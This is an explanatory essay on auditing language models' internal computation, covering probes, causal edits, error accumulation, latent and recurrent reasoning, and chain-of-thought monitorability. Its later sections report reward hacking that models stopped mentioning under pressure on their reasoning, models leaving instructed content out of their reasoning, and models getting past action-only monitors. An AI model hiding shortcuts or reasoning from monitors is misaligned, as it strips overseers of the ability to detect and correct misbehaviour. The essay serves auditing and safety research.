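Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a case in which this difference would have misled an auditor. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the answer is

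digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 7 and D = 1, we divide 255 by 7 to get about 36.4 and round down to 36. Dividing 36 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so the digit is 1. (In base 7, 255 is written 513, and position 1 is the middle digit.)

Three copies of a ten-layer model answered 99.83 per cent of questions correctly on combinations of number and base absent from their training data. Linear probes found each quantity in the formula roughly where a step-by-step calculation would put it. At the token that gives D, the probes recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. They recovered the final digit best late in the model, at the positions that produce the answer, with an R² of 0.94. An auditor with only these results could easily have concluded that the model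 followed the formula.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions receive from the D token by replacing the keys and values that those positions read there with ones from another prompt. When the other prompt differed only in D, the models switched to its answer 99.84 per cent of the time. When it differed only in N or only in B, they kept their original answer every time. If the D token were passing on the quotient, a different N should have changed the answer. With N = 300, for example, the quotient rounds down to 42 and the digit becomes 0. The D token was therefore passing on the position of the digit, and the answer positions did not use the quotient that probes could read there.

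The researchers also searched for a small set of attention connections that would preserve most of the model's accuracy. The sets they found kept about 28 per cent of the possible links between token positions, and the model still reached 93.4 per cent accuracy. In these sets, N, B and D travelled to the answer positions mostly separately and came together only there.

Darade and Thorat did not work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, so the models might still calculate a quotient there. They also studied small networks trained on a single task, and a large language model might pass on more of what it represents. But their models were accurate, the formula was explicit and the probes worked very well, which are better conditions than most auditors can expect. If probes can suggest the wrong procedure even under those conditions, an audit that relies on probes alone has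 produced only an untested hypothesis.

The quantities were already substantially readable before training, when the networks could not do the task, and in some cases almost as readable as afterwards. This part of the problem was visible without any intervention, so an auditor can start by running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. The next step is to find an edit, such as changing N here, for which the proposed procedure and the alternatives predict different answers.

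### Tests for symbol-like states

If the states in the invoice example are symbol-like, the auditor can name the variables, swap one value and predict the exact output. Changing the quantity from 6 to 8 should change the total from 47 to 61, and an answer of 60 would count as a failure. The model could give many other totals, so even a few exact successes are good evidence.

The auditor should also predict which edits will change nothing. Copying the quantity state from another invoice for six items should leave the total at 47, even if those items cost £20 each. If the total changes, the copied state encodes more than the quantity.

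Finally, the edits should work for combinations that the auditor didn't use to find the variables. Suppose 9 appeared only as a price in the examples the auditor used. Setting the quantity to 9 should still give 7 × 9 + 5 = 68. If this fails while familiar combinations succeed, the auditor may have found a list of separate states instead of a price and a quantity that can each take any value.

McCoy's edits to GPT-OSS-20b were tests of this kind, and on average they succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. That is enough to conclude that the edited states affect the output roughly as the symbolic description predicts, but not that the description can replace the model.

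The average can hide large differences between types of edit. If 28 types always worked and three never did, the average over all 31 would also be 0.903. McCoy's results were less extreme, since several types fell between 0.89 and 0.98, but an auditor needs the figure for the variable being checked. That figure is also uncertain, with only 100 trials for each type. If 90 of 100 edits succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 83 to 94 per cent. Even if all 100 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

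The pattern of failed edits also matters. Failures scattered at random might come from small inaccuracies in the fitted formula. If failures cluster on certain inputs, such as negative numbers, the model may handle those inputs with a different procedure. An auditor who reports only the success rate would miss such a pattern.

An edit can fail because the researchers' description is wrong, even when the model's calculation is right. An edit can also succeed while a second procedure, which the auditor hasn't described, affects the answer in other cases. A 90 per cent success rate for edits therefore doesn't mean that the model's own reasoning steps are 90 per cent reliable. If they were, and errors were independent, a chain of ten steps would be free of errors only 35 per cent of the time.

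### Tests for magnitude-like states

For a magnitude-like state, a claim about the model's procedure has to include a working range, an error bound and any threshold at which the output changes. An auditor might claim, for example, that on lines of 15 to 150 characters, Haiku tracks the line's length to within a few characters and starts a new line when the next word is longer than the space left. To test this, the auditor could edit the tracked length in small steps and check that the probability of a new line changes near the predicted threshold.

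The error bound is hard to set from probes alone. Probes for Haiku's character count were typically off by about 5 characters, yet the model started a new line before "aluminum", which would have overrun the limit by one character. Later attention heads combine several signals, so the model can be more precise than any one probe. A probe could also be more precise than the model if it reads information that later layers do not use. The bound should therefore be based on how the output responds to edits to the model's states and to changes in the input.

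A fixed bound may not work across the whole range. If a model's judgements follow Weber's law with a Weber fraction of 0.2, it needs a difference of 2 to tell numbers apart near 10, but a difference of 100 near 500. Cacioli tested whether precision inside the models falls as numbers get larger, and found that it did at 31 of 33 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but not in Mistral-7B-Instruct. This is weak evidence, because the measure counted precision as lower wherever the representations of neighbouring test numbers were further apart, and the larger test numbers were further apart to begin with. An auditor would have to measure precision directly in each model, for numbers of several sizes.

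Current measurements are too rough for most audits. Cacioli's confidence interval for Llama's Weber fraction is so wide that the model might need a difference of anywhere from 20 to 180 to tell two numbers near 500 apart. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the estimate was 0.18 but the interval reached 1.53, partly because the model was so accurate that its errors gave little information about its threshold.

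An auditor also has to look for inputs that bias the estimate, since averaging over many tests removes random error but not bias. Knowing how the model builds the estimate can help the auditor find them. Such knowledge helped researchers discover that "@@" disrupts Haiku's line breaks, and a test set of ordinary prose would probably never have included that string.

Some procedures need both kinds of test. When Haiku adds, the last digit has to be right every time, but the rough estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. The auditor can use the symbol-like part to work out how much error to allow in the magnitude-like part.

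### How errors build up, and what rounding does

An error that is harmless in one step can matter after ten. Suppose a procedure keeps track of a whole number, and each step adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After ten steps, the standard deviation of the total error is

0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32

Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong result if the error is larger than 0.5, which is about 1.6 standard deviations. This happens about 11 per cent of the time.

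If the procedure instead rounds after every step, with the same noise per step, each step starts from a whole number. A step then fails only if its own noise exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. The chance of this is about 6 in 10 million, so the chance that at least one of ten steps fails is about 6 in a million.

Rounding also protects against a small bias, but not against large noise:

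| Error added at each step | Failures when rounding only at the end | Failures when rounding at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.1 | 11% | 6 in a million |
| Noise of 0.1 and a bias of +0.1 | 94% | 3 in 10,000 |
| Noise of 0.3 | 60% | 54% |

In the second row, ten biases of 0.1 add up to 1, so without rounding along the way the result is usually one too high. In the third row, the noise in a single step is often large enough to push the value past the halfway point, and rounding then turns a small error into an error of one.

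Without rounding, the result also depends on how each step treats the errors it receives. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give a formula for this. If every step multiplies the existing error by L and adds noise with variance σ², then for a single number the variance after M steps is

σ² × (1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L²⁽ᴹ⁻¹⁾)

With noise of 0.1 and ten steps, the failure rate rises from 11 to 34 per cent if each step enlarges earlier errors by a tenth (L = 1.1), and falls to 2 per cent if each step shrinks them by a tenth (L = 0.9). Zou and colleagues note that errors accumulate even when each step shrinks them, but in that case the variance levels off, so a long procedure need not fail.

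Re-discretising a state means returning it to one of a fixed set of values, as rounding does. This makes verification much easier because an auditor can check each step separately. If every step takes exact values to exact values, the chance that the whole procedure fails is at most the sum of each step's chance of failing. Without re-discretising, ten steps could each pass a test with a tolerance of 0.3 and still give the wrong answer together. The auditor would have to measure how errors grow from step to step and whether they tend to point in the same direction.

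### Where transformers re-discretise

Transformers re-discretise when they write a token, because the program picks one token and feeds its standard vector back in. If the program always picks the highest-scoring token, small changes to the scores have no effect unless they change which token ranks first. The gap between the top two scores is therefore a safety margin, and Zou and colleagues show that the top token's probability sets its minimum size. The gap is at least 4.6 when that probability is 0.99, but is only guaranteed to be 0.4 when it is 0.6.

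The researchers compared written-out reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its final activation back as the next input without choosing a token. They trained two versions of GPT-2 on school mathematics problems and added noise to their internal states. The version that wrote out its steps kept the same accuracy until the noise reached a certain level, then got worse quickly. The latent version got worse with any noise. We would expect this difference if the first version rounds its states and the latent version doesn't, although the researchers did not add the noise at exactly the same place in both.

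Writing down only some of the steps also helps. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, trained models to write a few important tokens and do the rest of the reasoning latently. Numbers made up a much larger share of the tokens these models wrote than of ordinary reasoning text. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, their method withstood added noise better than fully latent reasoning. The choice of tokens also affected scores. On four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 65.4 per cent when trained to write the most important tokens, 64.1 per cent with random tokens, 62.1 per cent with the least important tokens and 62.0 per cent with fully latent reasoning.

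*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving system, reports a more extreme result with a 135-million-parameter model. When the model passed information between reasoning steps as continuous vectors, later steps could read it back only about 2 per cent of the time. The information was preserved only if the model tied it to discrete tokens. The comparison used the same number of training steps for each method, so the continuous vectors may just have been harder to learn to use.

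A written token does not remove all earlier noise, because later tokens in an ordinary transformer can also attend to the activations at earlier positions, which the model never rounds to a symbol. Zou and colleagues describe the token as a reset that lets the next step begin from a clean symbol, but if a model writes "42" after computing 41.6, a later step might use the written number, the earlier activation or both. An auditor can test this by changing the written number and leaving the earlier activations alone. If the final answer doesn't change to match, the model did not rely on the written number.

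Transformers may also do something like rounding within a single forward pass. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output stayed almost the same over long stretches, then changed sharply at a boundary. Untrained models did not show this pattern. The boundaries became sharper with training and were sharper in larger models.

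A rounding mechanism should do more than ignore small changes. It should pull states towards particular values or features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this by pushing activations along directions that probably correspond to features, such as wealth or gender, and along mixtures of two such directions. They measured how large a push had to be to have a substantial effect near the end of the model. For a push with parts x and y along the two directions, they fitted the boundary

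(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1

where x₀ and y₀ are the sizes needed along each direction alone. If p is 2, the model responds to a mixture just as it does to a pure direction. If p is larger, it resists mixtures more, as it should if it treats them as noise. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. The average over 318 pairs was 2.42, compared with 2.03 for random directions, and five other models gave similar results.

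The effect is consistent but small. With p at 2.40, an equal mixture has to be only about 6 per cent larger than a pure push to have the same effect. If each feature had an independent threshold, the mixture would have to be 41 per cent larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network whose features they knew, slightly inaccurate directions lowered p from above 3 to between 2.3 and 2.6.

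They also mention that the model might be pulling activations back towards the curve or surface on which they normally lie. This would help much less with magnitudes, because rounding can correct an error only if there are gaps between the valid states. If noise pushes an activation off Haiku's character-count curve, such a mechanism could bring it back. But if noise moves the activation along the curve from 42 to 44, the new state is a normal one for a line of 44 characters, and nothing about it shows that it is wrong.

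Error correction can also mislead an auditor who relies on edits. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that when researchers added a vector to a model's residual stream, its effect along that direction shrank over the following layers. Those layers must have partly cancelled the vector, because it would have kept its size if they had only diluted it by adding other content. If an edit has no effect, the model may not use the variable, or it may have removed the edit as noise. An auditor should therefore try edits of several sizes, and prefer full swaps between values that the model actually produces.

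None of these experiments shows that a model rounds the intermediate results of its reasoning within a forward pass, because they tested general robustness or features such as gender, not quantities like the running total in a sum. An auditor could test a particular variable by shifting it three-tenths of the way from one value to the next and measuring it again some layers later, then repeating the test with a shift of seven-tenths. If the variable returns to its original value after the first shift and ends at the next value after the second, the model is rounding it. Until someone has run this test on the variable in question, it is safer to assume that errors carry over from layer to layer.

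## Computation that the written reasoning does not show

A model makes a full pass through all its layers for every token it writes, so a chain of thought can show only a small part of the computation behind it. Hidden computation is computation that affects the answer but does not appear in the chain of thought. It takes three forms:

- **Work within one forward pass.** Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas without writing "Texas".
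- **Reasons left out of the text.** When Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1 but did not mention its rough estimate of the sum.
- **Reasoning carried in vectors.** Some models can pass a vector from one step to the next instead of a token, so several steps of reasoning may leave no text at all.

None of these cases requires an intent to conceal. Haiku only had to name a city in response to the prompt about Dallas, not explain its answer, and it probably learned to explain addition from people who carry digits. Most hidden computation also doesn't matter to an auditor. A bank checking whether a loan applicant's surname affected a decision does not need to know how the model recognised a phone number.

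Unwritten steps within a forward pass can overlap with unstated reasons, since an unmentioned surname would have to influence the answer through ordinary forward passes. A model's design limits how many steps it can take in one pass, but the model can leave even a simple reason out of its written reasoning.

### What one token can carry

After each pass, the program picks one token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most

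log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Most tokens carry much less, because a token to which the model gave probability p carries only −log₂ p bits. If the model was already 50 per cent likely to write "therefore", writing it adds one bit.

An activation made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, the maximum capacity of almost 4,000 tokens. The model can use only a fraction of this, because most of the possible combinations of values never occur, and because later layers read the activation through weighted sums and dot products, which the last few bits of each number barely affect.

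A rough estimate can start from superposition, in which a model stores many features but activates only a few at a time. Suppose that a model has a million features, that exactly 100 are active at once, and that later layers can tell only whether each one is on or off. The number of possible states is the number of ways to choose 100 items from a million, which gives

log₂ C(1,000,000, 100) ≈ 1,470 bits

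That is as much as about 88 tokens could carry. If later layers could also distinguish eight strengths for each active feature, this would add 100 × 3 = 300 bits. A vector's capacity depends partly on its resolution, the smallest difference in magnitude that affects the rest of the model, so nobody can calculate the capacity from the number of dimensions alone.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

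In an ordinary transformer, later positions can also attend to earlier activations, so much more than 16.6 bits can move forward. But information has to move up a layer whenever it passes between positions, and it can return to the bottom layer only as a token. The same is true of the transformers that Grant and colleagues trained to count.

Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each step of a calculation takes two layers and needs the previous step's result. The model can do at most 40 steps before it has to write something. A 200-step calculation takes at least five passes through the layers, so the model has to write intermediate results as text at least four times. It would probably have to write more often, because one token may not be enough to record an intermediate result.

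A longer prompt does not raise the 40-step limit, because extra positions let the model do more work in parallel but do not add layers. Some demanding tasks need few layers because their work can be done in parallel. For example, a model can check whether a name appears on a list of 100 by comparing it with every entry at once.

Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad for a model's notes to itself, and credits it with most of the advances in models' reasoning over the previous two years. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that reading these notes for signs of an intent to misbehave was a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile safety method. One reason the method works is that a model has to write some intermediate results as text when a plan needs more sequential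 steps than the depth of one forward pass allows.

But the depth limit guarantees only that the model writes something. A reader may not be able to follow it, and it may leave out some of the reasons for the answer. For example, a model could write down each subtotal of a loan applicant's income without mentioning that the applicant's surname influenced its decision.

### Continuous thoughts

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a form of latent reasoning that does not need text. The model feeds its final activation, which they called a continuous thought, back in as input instead of a token. Each continuous thought begins a new pass at the bottom layer, so a model with 80 layers could use four of them to finish the 200-step calculation without writing anything.

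The researchers first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced more of the written steps with continuous thoughts at each stage. In their experiments with GPT-2, the method did better than written reasoning on logic problems that required a lot of search, but worse on school mathematics.

One explanation for the success at search is that a vector can hold several possibilities at once, whereas a written step usually commits to one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues worked this out mathematically in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), for the problem of finding which places one can reach in a network of one-way links. Here is a small example:

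A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, G → F

The question is whether a traveller who starts at A can reach E or F. A written solution might go from A to B to D, find a dead end, return to A and try C. A model with continuous thoughts can follow both routes together. If each place has a vector of length 1, and these vectors are at right angles, the thoughts can be

start: a

after one step: (a + b + c) / √3

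after two steps: (a + b + c + d + e) / √5

Attention compares the current thought with the starting place of each link to get from one line to the next. After one step, the dot product is 1/√3, or about 0.58, for the links that leave A, B and C, and zero for the link that leaves G. The model adds the destinations of the matching links and rescales the result. After two steps, the thought's dot product with e is about 0.45 and its dot product with f is zero, so the answer is E.

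Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve these route-finding problems in D continuous thoughts, where D is the greatest number of links on any shortest route. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of places. A faster written method may exist, so the proof doesn't show that written reasoning needs this many steps. Zhu and colleagues also found that training produced continuous thoughts that mix several routes, without any instruction to explore more than one.

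### Whether such states are analog or only unread

The numbers in a continuous thought can vary smoothly, but that does not make the thought analog. In the example, the vector for each place is arbitrary, so b and c don't reflect where B and C are. If every place in the mixture has the same strength, the thought works like a list of symbols, although reading it requires knowing which vector stands for which place.

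If a state represents temperature by a magnitude, the point halfway between the states for 10 °C and 20 °C should stand for about 15 °C. The point halfway between b and c instead stands for both B and C at once, rather than a place between them, and the next step should reach both D and E. A researcher could put such a halfway state into a model and see which happens.

The strengths in the mixture could still be analog. A trained model might use 0.9b + 0.1c when the route through B looks much more promising than the route through C. If each place's strength rises with how promising its route is, and later steps use that strength, the thought is a hybrid, like the thermometer whose colour also shows cloud cover. Arbitrary vectors represent the places, and their magnitudes represent how promising the routes are.

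In Zou and colleagues' tests, any added noise made GPT-2's latent reasoning worse. We can't tell from this whether the model reasons with magnitudes or with a mixture of symbols. We would expect noise to disrupt magnitudes, but also to disrupt a mixture in which two routes have almost equal strengths, because a little noise could change which one is stronger.

Whether a state is analog or symbolic therefore does not determine whether people can read it. Haiku's "Texas" state never appeared in the text, but it behaved much like a symbol when researchers replaced it. Text can also describe magnitudes, such as "about 40 metres".

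Whether a hidden state is analog or symbolic affects how well someone could translate it into words. A state that marks eight of 100 places as reachable carries at most log₂ C(100, 8), or about 37 bits, so a short list of names could convey it exactly. If the state also favours place C over place B by 0.52 to 0.48, the translation "B or C" loses the preference, and "probably C" exaggerates it. A translator could write down the numbers instead, but would need to know how precisely the model uses them. A few decimal places might be enough for one decision but too few for a long series of steps.

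### Recurrent depth and the dispute over Astra

A model can also gain depth by running some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and a model that does it a looped transformer. Suppose that the 80-layer model runs its middle 40 layers three times. Its depth becomes

20 + 3 × 40 + 20 = 160 layers

The model could now take 80 dependent steps in one pass instead of 40, so the 200-step calculation would have to go through text at least twice instead of four times. The model needs no extra weights, because it reuses the same layers. Hashim explains that this makes the technique commercially attractive, because a developer can get better performance from a smaller and cheaper model.

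Looping extends hidden reasoning by a fixed amount for each token. Continuous thoughts can extend it much further because a model can produce many in a row without writing anything. The states that pass through a loop could be symbols, magnitudes or a mixture, since looping does not determine their format.

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model Astra, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. According to Hashim, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this, if confirmed, might be the biggest setback for AI safety so far. Greenblatt and others feared a move towards "neuralese", their word for reasoning in a form that people cannot reliably understand.

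Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which urged developers to consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor models' reasoning.

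Pachocki's figure of at most twice the depth of GPT-4 is good evidence against the claim that Astra reasons mainly in neuralese. Doubling the depth is a modest increase, like the one from 80 to 160 layers above, and a model of that depth still has to write out steps during long calculations. However, outsiders can't convert the figure into a maximum number of layers, because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not say how many it has. The figure also doesn't show how much a model does in each layer, and two models of equal depth can differ greatly in what they solve without writing.

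Some of Astra's critics object to any step, however small, that makes written reasoning less informative. They want a norm against giving up the monitoring of written reasoning for better performance, and they think a small exception makes larger ones easier to justify. Measuring depth can't resolve that objection, because it concerns what other developers will do next.

OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this finding from the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. The decline fits the report about recurrence, but it doesn't show that recurrence caused it, since the developers may have changed many other things between models.

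### How much models can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has directly measured what models can solve without written steps. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) draw on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models and conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

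In one test, researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would probably need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model the researchers had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. These figures come from *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网科技).

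The increase is nearly sevenfold, although Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. Both ratios can be right because student-minutes measure how hard a problem is for people, not how many sequential steps a model needs. A model might recognise a type of problem that a student has to work out, or try several approaches in parallel. Still, the comparison shows why a limit on depth is a poor guide to how much a model can solve without written reasoning.

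Changes to a model's design are not the only cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how the stages of training, as well as the model's architecture, affect two quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | What can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT capability | How well a model reasons without a written chain of thought | Lower perplexity in the base model, and some changes to the architecture |
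| CoT controllability | How well a model can control what its chain of thought contains | Reinforcement learning, and training on text that models wrote |

A base model is one that has learned only to predict text, before developers train it to be an assistant. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which the model tries tasks and developers reward good results.

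Perplexity and the ability to reason without written steps are plausibly linked, because a base model makes each prediction in a single pass. When a textbook states a problem and gives only the answer, a model that can work out the answer within one pass predicts the next token better than one that can't. Ordinary training therefore rewards hidden computation whenever the text leaves out the steps. If so, models would get better at reasoning without writing even if their depth stayed the same.

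In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (5 December 2026), draganover collected further evidence of this link. draganover argues that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without writing, and that looped architectures can increase it further. The post also calls for every leading developer to publish how perplexity and this ability are related in its own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes perplexity alone, because newer models usually also differ in data, size and design.

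OpenAI calls both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability, the degree to which people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. A model's skill at reasoning without writing sets a limit on what it could do unseen, but a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps when it is free to. OpenAI's earlier paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported that most models were fairly easy to monitor and that longer chains of thought made them easier to monitor. It also found that monitors that read the reasoning could be far more effective than those that saw only actions and outputs.

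The change mostly affects what an auditor can infer from missing text. If a model cannot solve a type of problem without writing, and its chain of thought contains no work on such a problem, it probably did not solve one. That inference gets weaker as the model gets better at solving problems without writing. By the institute's measure, an auditor could draw this inference about mathematics problems rated at ten minutes for every model tested before Astra, but not for Astra. Separate tests are needed to show whether the same figures hold for other kinds of work, such as planning or writing software.

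These tests count Astra's correct answers but do not show what steps it took to reach them, or whether its intermediate states were symbols or magnitudes.

### Reasons that models leave out

A model can leave a reason out of its chain of thought even if the chain is long and the model has little depth to spare, because a single fact may be enough to change a decision. Researchers therefore need different tests to learn how often this happens and what makes it more common.

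Google analysed one cause in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published alongside Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The analysis concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program that sorts any list might write one that contains only the answers to the lists in the test.

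The company looked back at a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, training put pressure on the written reasoning itself, not just on the results. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main findings:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Words related to hacking in its reasoning | down 61% |
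| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start would have taken 126 at the end. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Hacking vocabulary fell much more, by 61 per cent, so the model may have gone on describing many of its shortcuts in milder terms.

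Google also had a comparable run from after it stopped making the reasoning visible to the training process. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning, rather than reward hacking alone, caused the silence. There were only two runs, both small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

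This result could occur without any intent to conceal. If training gives lower scores to reasoning that mentions shortcuts, such reasoning becomes less common, whether or not the shortcuts do. Choosing a shortcut may also have taken very little computation, so even a shallow model that had to write out long calculations could have left it unmentioned.

Controllability, a model's ability to leave something out of its chain of thought when asked, is easier to measure. Researchers tell a model to avoid certain content in its reasoning and check whether it complies. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models were generally poor at this, which was reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning text would have trouble misleading people with it.

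凤凰网科技 reports that in the AI Security Institute's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at following instructions to leave things out of their written reasoning, but still struggled to do this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute limits this finding to models that had explicit instructions, and gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. In a separate test, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions, so monitoring actions alone does not fully make up for less informative text.

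Newer models do not always score higher on controllability. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models as of October 2026, but nobody noticed its high score when Google released it because the benchmark did not yet exist. Rauno Arike replied that the model seemed to be an outlier in several ways. An auditor would therefore have to test each model rather than infer its score from its release date or from the scores of another developer's models.

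## What the tools for finding hidden computation assume about internal states

An auditor who doesn't know what hidden computation a model might contain has to search its activations with general tools. Researchers design each tool around an assumption about what internal states look like, so the tool can miss other kinds of states.

Suppose that an applicant's surname does affect the loan decisions of the bank's model but doesn't appear in the written reasoning. The effect could come from a symbol-like state, such as a flag that is on for certain surnames and off for the rest. It could also come from a magnitude-like state, such as an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay, which falls from 64 to 62 per cent for those surnames. The auditor doesn't know that surnames affect the decisions, or which kind of state is responsible.

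### Probes and other linear readouts

A linear probe reads one variable as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Training it requires examples labelled with that variable, so a probe could confirm a suspicion about surnames only if an auditor already had one. Probes are more useful for general warning signs, such as whether a model is lying. If the variable is represented along a direction, a probe can be accurate and use little enough compute to run on every token. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works.

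More training data can't remove the limits of a weighted sum. Suppose the bank's model records the type of surname, s, and the type of postcode, p, each as 0 or 1, and rejects applicants whose types don't match. A probe's score is w₁s + w₂p + b, so whatever the weights are,

score(0, 0) + score(1, 1) = score(0, 1) + score(1, 0)

since both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. A probe for mismatches would have to give high scores to both cases on the right and low scores to both on the left, which is impossible. A later layer may compute the mismatch and store it along a direction of its own, where a probe could read it. But an auditor who probed only the earlier layer would find nothing.

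The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does not require researchers to choose a variable. It uses a linear map at each layer to turn activations into words from the model's vocabulary. Researchers calculate the map by measuring how small changes to an activation affect later computation, then averaging over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits a map to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. This kind of lens suits states that match a word, such as "Texas", but not a state such as "two points less likely to repay than with another surname", which no word in the vocabulary expresses.

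### Sparse autoencoders and curves

A sparse autoencoder is built on the assumption that a few features from a long list, each with its own direction and strength, are enough to rebuild each activation. The surname flag fits this assumption well because it needs only one direction. If the flag is common enough in the autoencoder's training data, the auditor might find it without having thought to look for surnames.

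Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define multi-dimensional features, which nobody can split into simpler, separate ones. In the notation of Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, an activation is then

activation = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + …

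where each f is a short list of numbers and each S is a matrix that places the list in activation space. For the surname flag, f is a single number. For a day of the week, it could be the cosine and sine of an angle.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features automatically in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, including circles for the days of the week and the months. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months. An autoencoder can therefore help researchers find a curve, but it returns the curve in pieces that they have to put back together.

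The weekdays may not form a continuous circle. In ordinary text, some activations seem to lie between the points for two neighbouring days. The model might be representing times between the days, or the rest of the text might be shifting all seven points together. To distinguish these explanations, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) collected about 50,000 excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced the last word with each of the seven days in turn. If the surrounding text causes the shifts, a point between Monday and Tuesday stands for no particular time, and the weekdays are closer to seven symbols arranged in a circle. Seven separate features would then describe them well. But Engels and colleagues found that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, which seven separate features would hide.

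Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that they could slightly improve their training score by "tiling" the circle with more units. A simplified calculation shows why. Training penalises the total strength of the active units. Suppose each unit has a direction of length 1, and the angle between neighbours is θ. To rebuild a point halfway between two units exactly, their strengths must add up to 1/cos(θ/2):

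| Units on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Total strength at a halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.02 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.005 |

Each doubling lowers the penalty by less than the one before. Units that an autoencoder uses for finer tiles are not available for rare features, such as a flag for a few surnames, so a common curve could make the autoencoder more likely to miss an unrelated symbol.

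Tiling also makes small shifts easy to overlook. Suppose one feature stands for a 60 per cent chance that an applicant will repay, and its neighbour stands for 70 per cent. An estimate of 64 per cent for one applicant gives the features strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, and an estimate of 62 per cent for another gives 0.8 and 0.2. The same two features are active in both cases, so an auditor who compares lists of active features would see no difference between the applicants, though one who compares strengths might.

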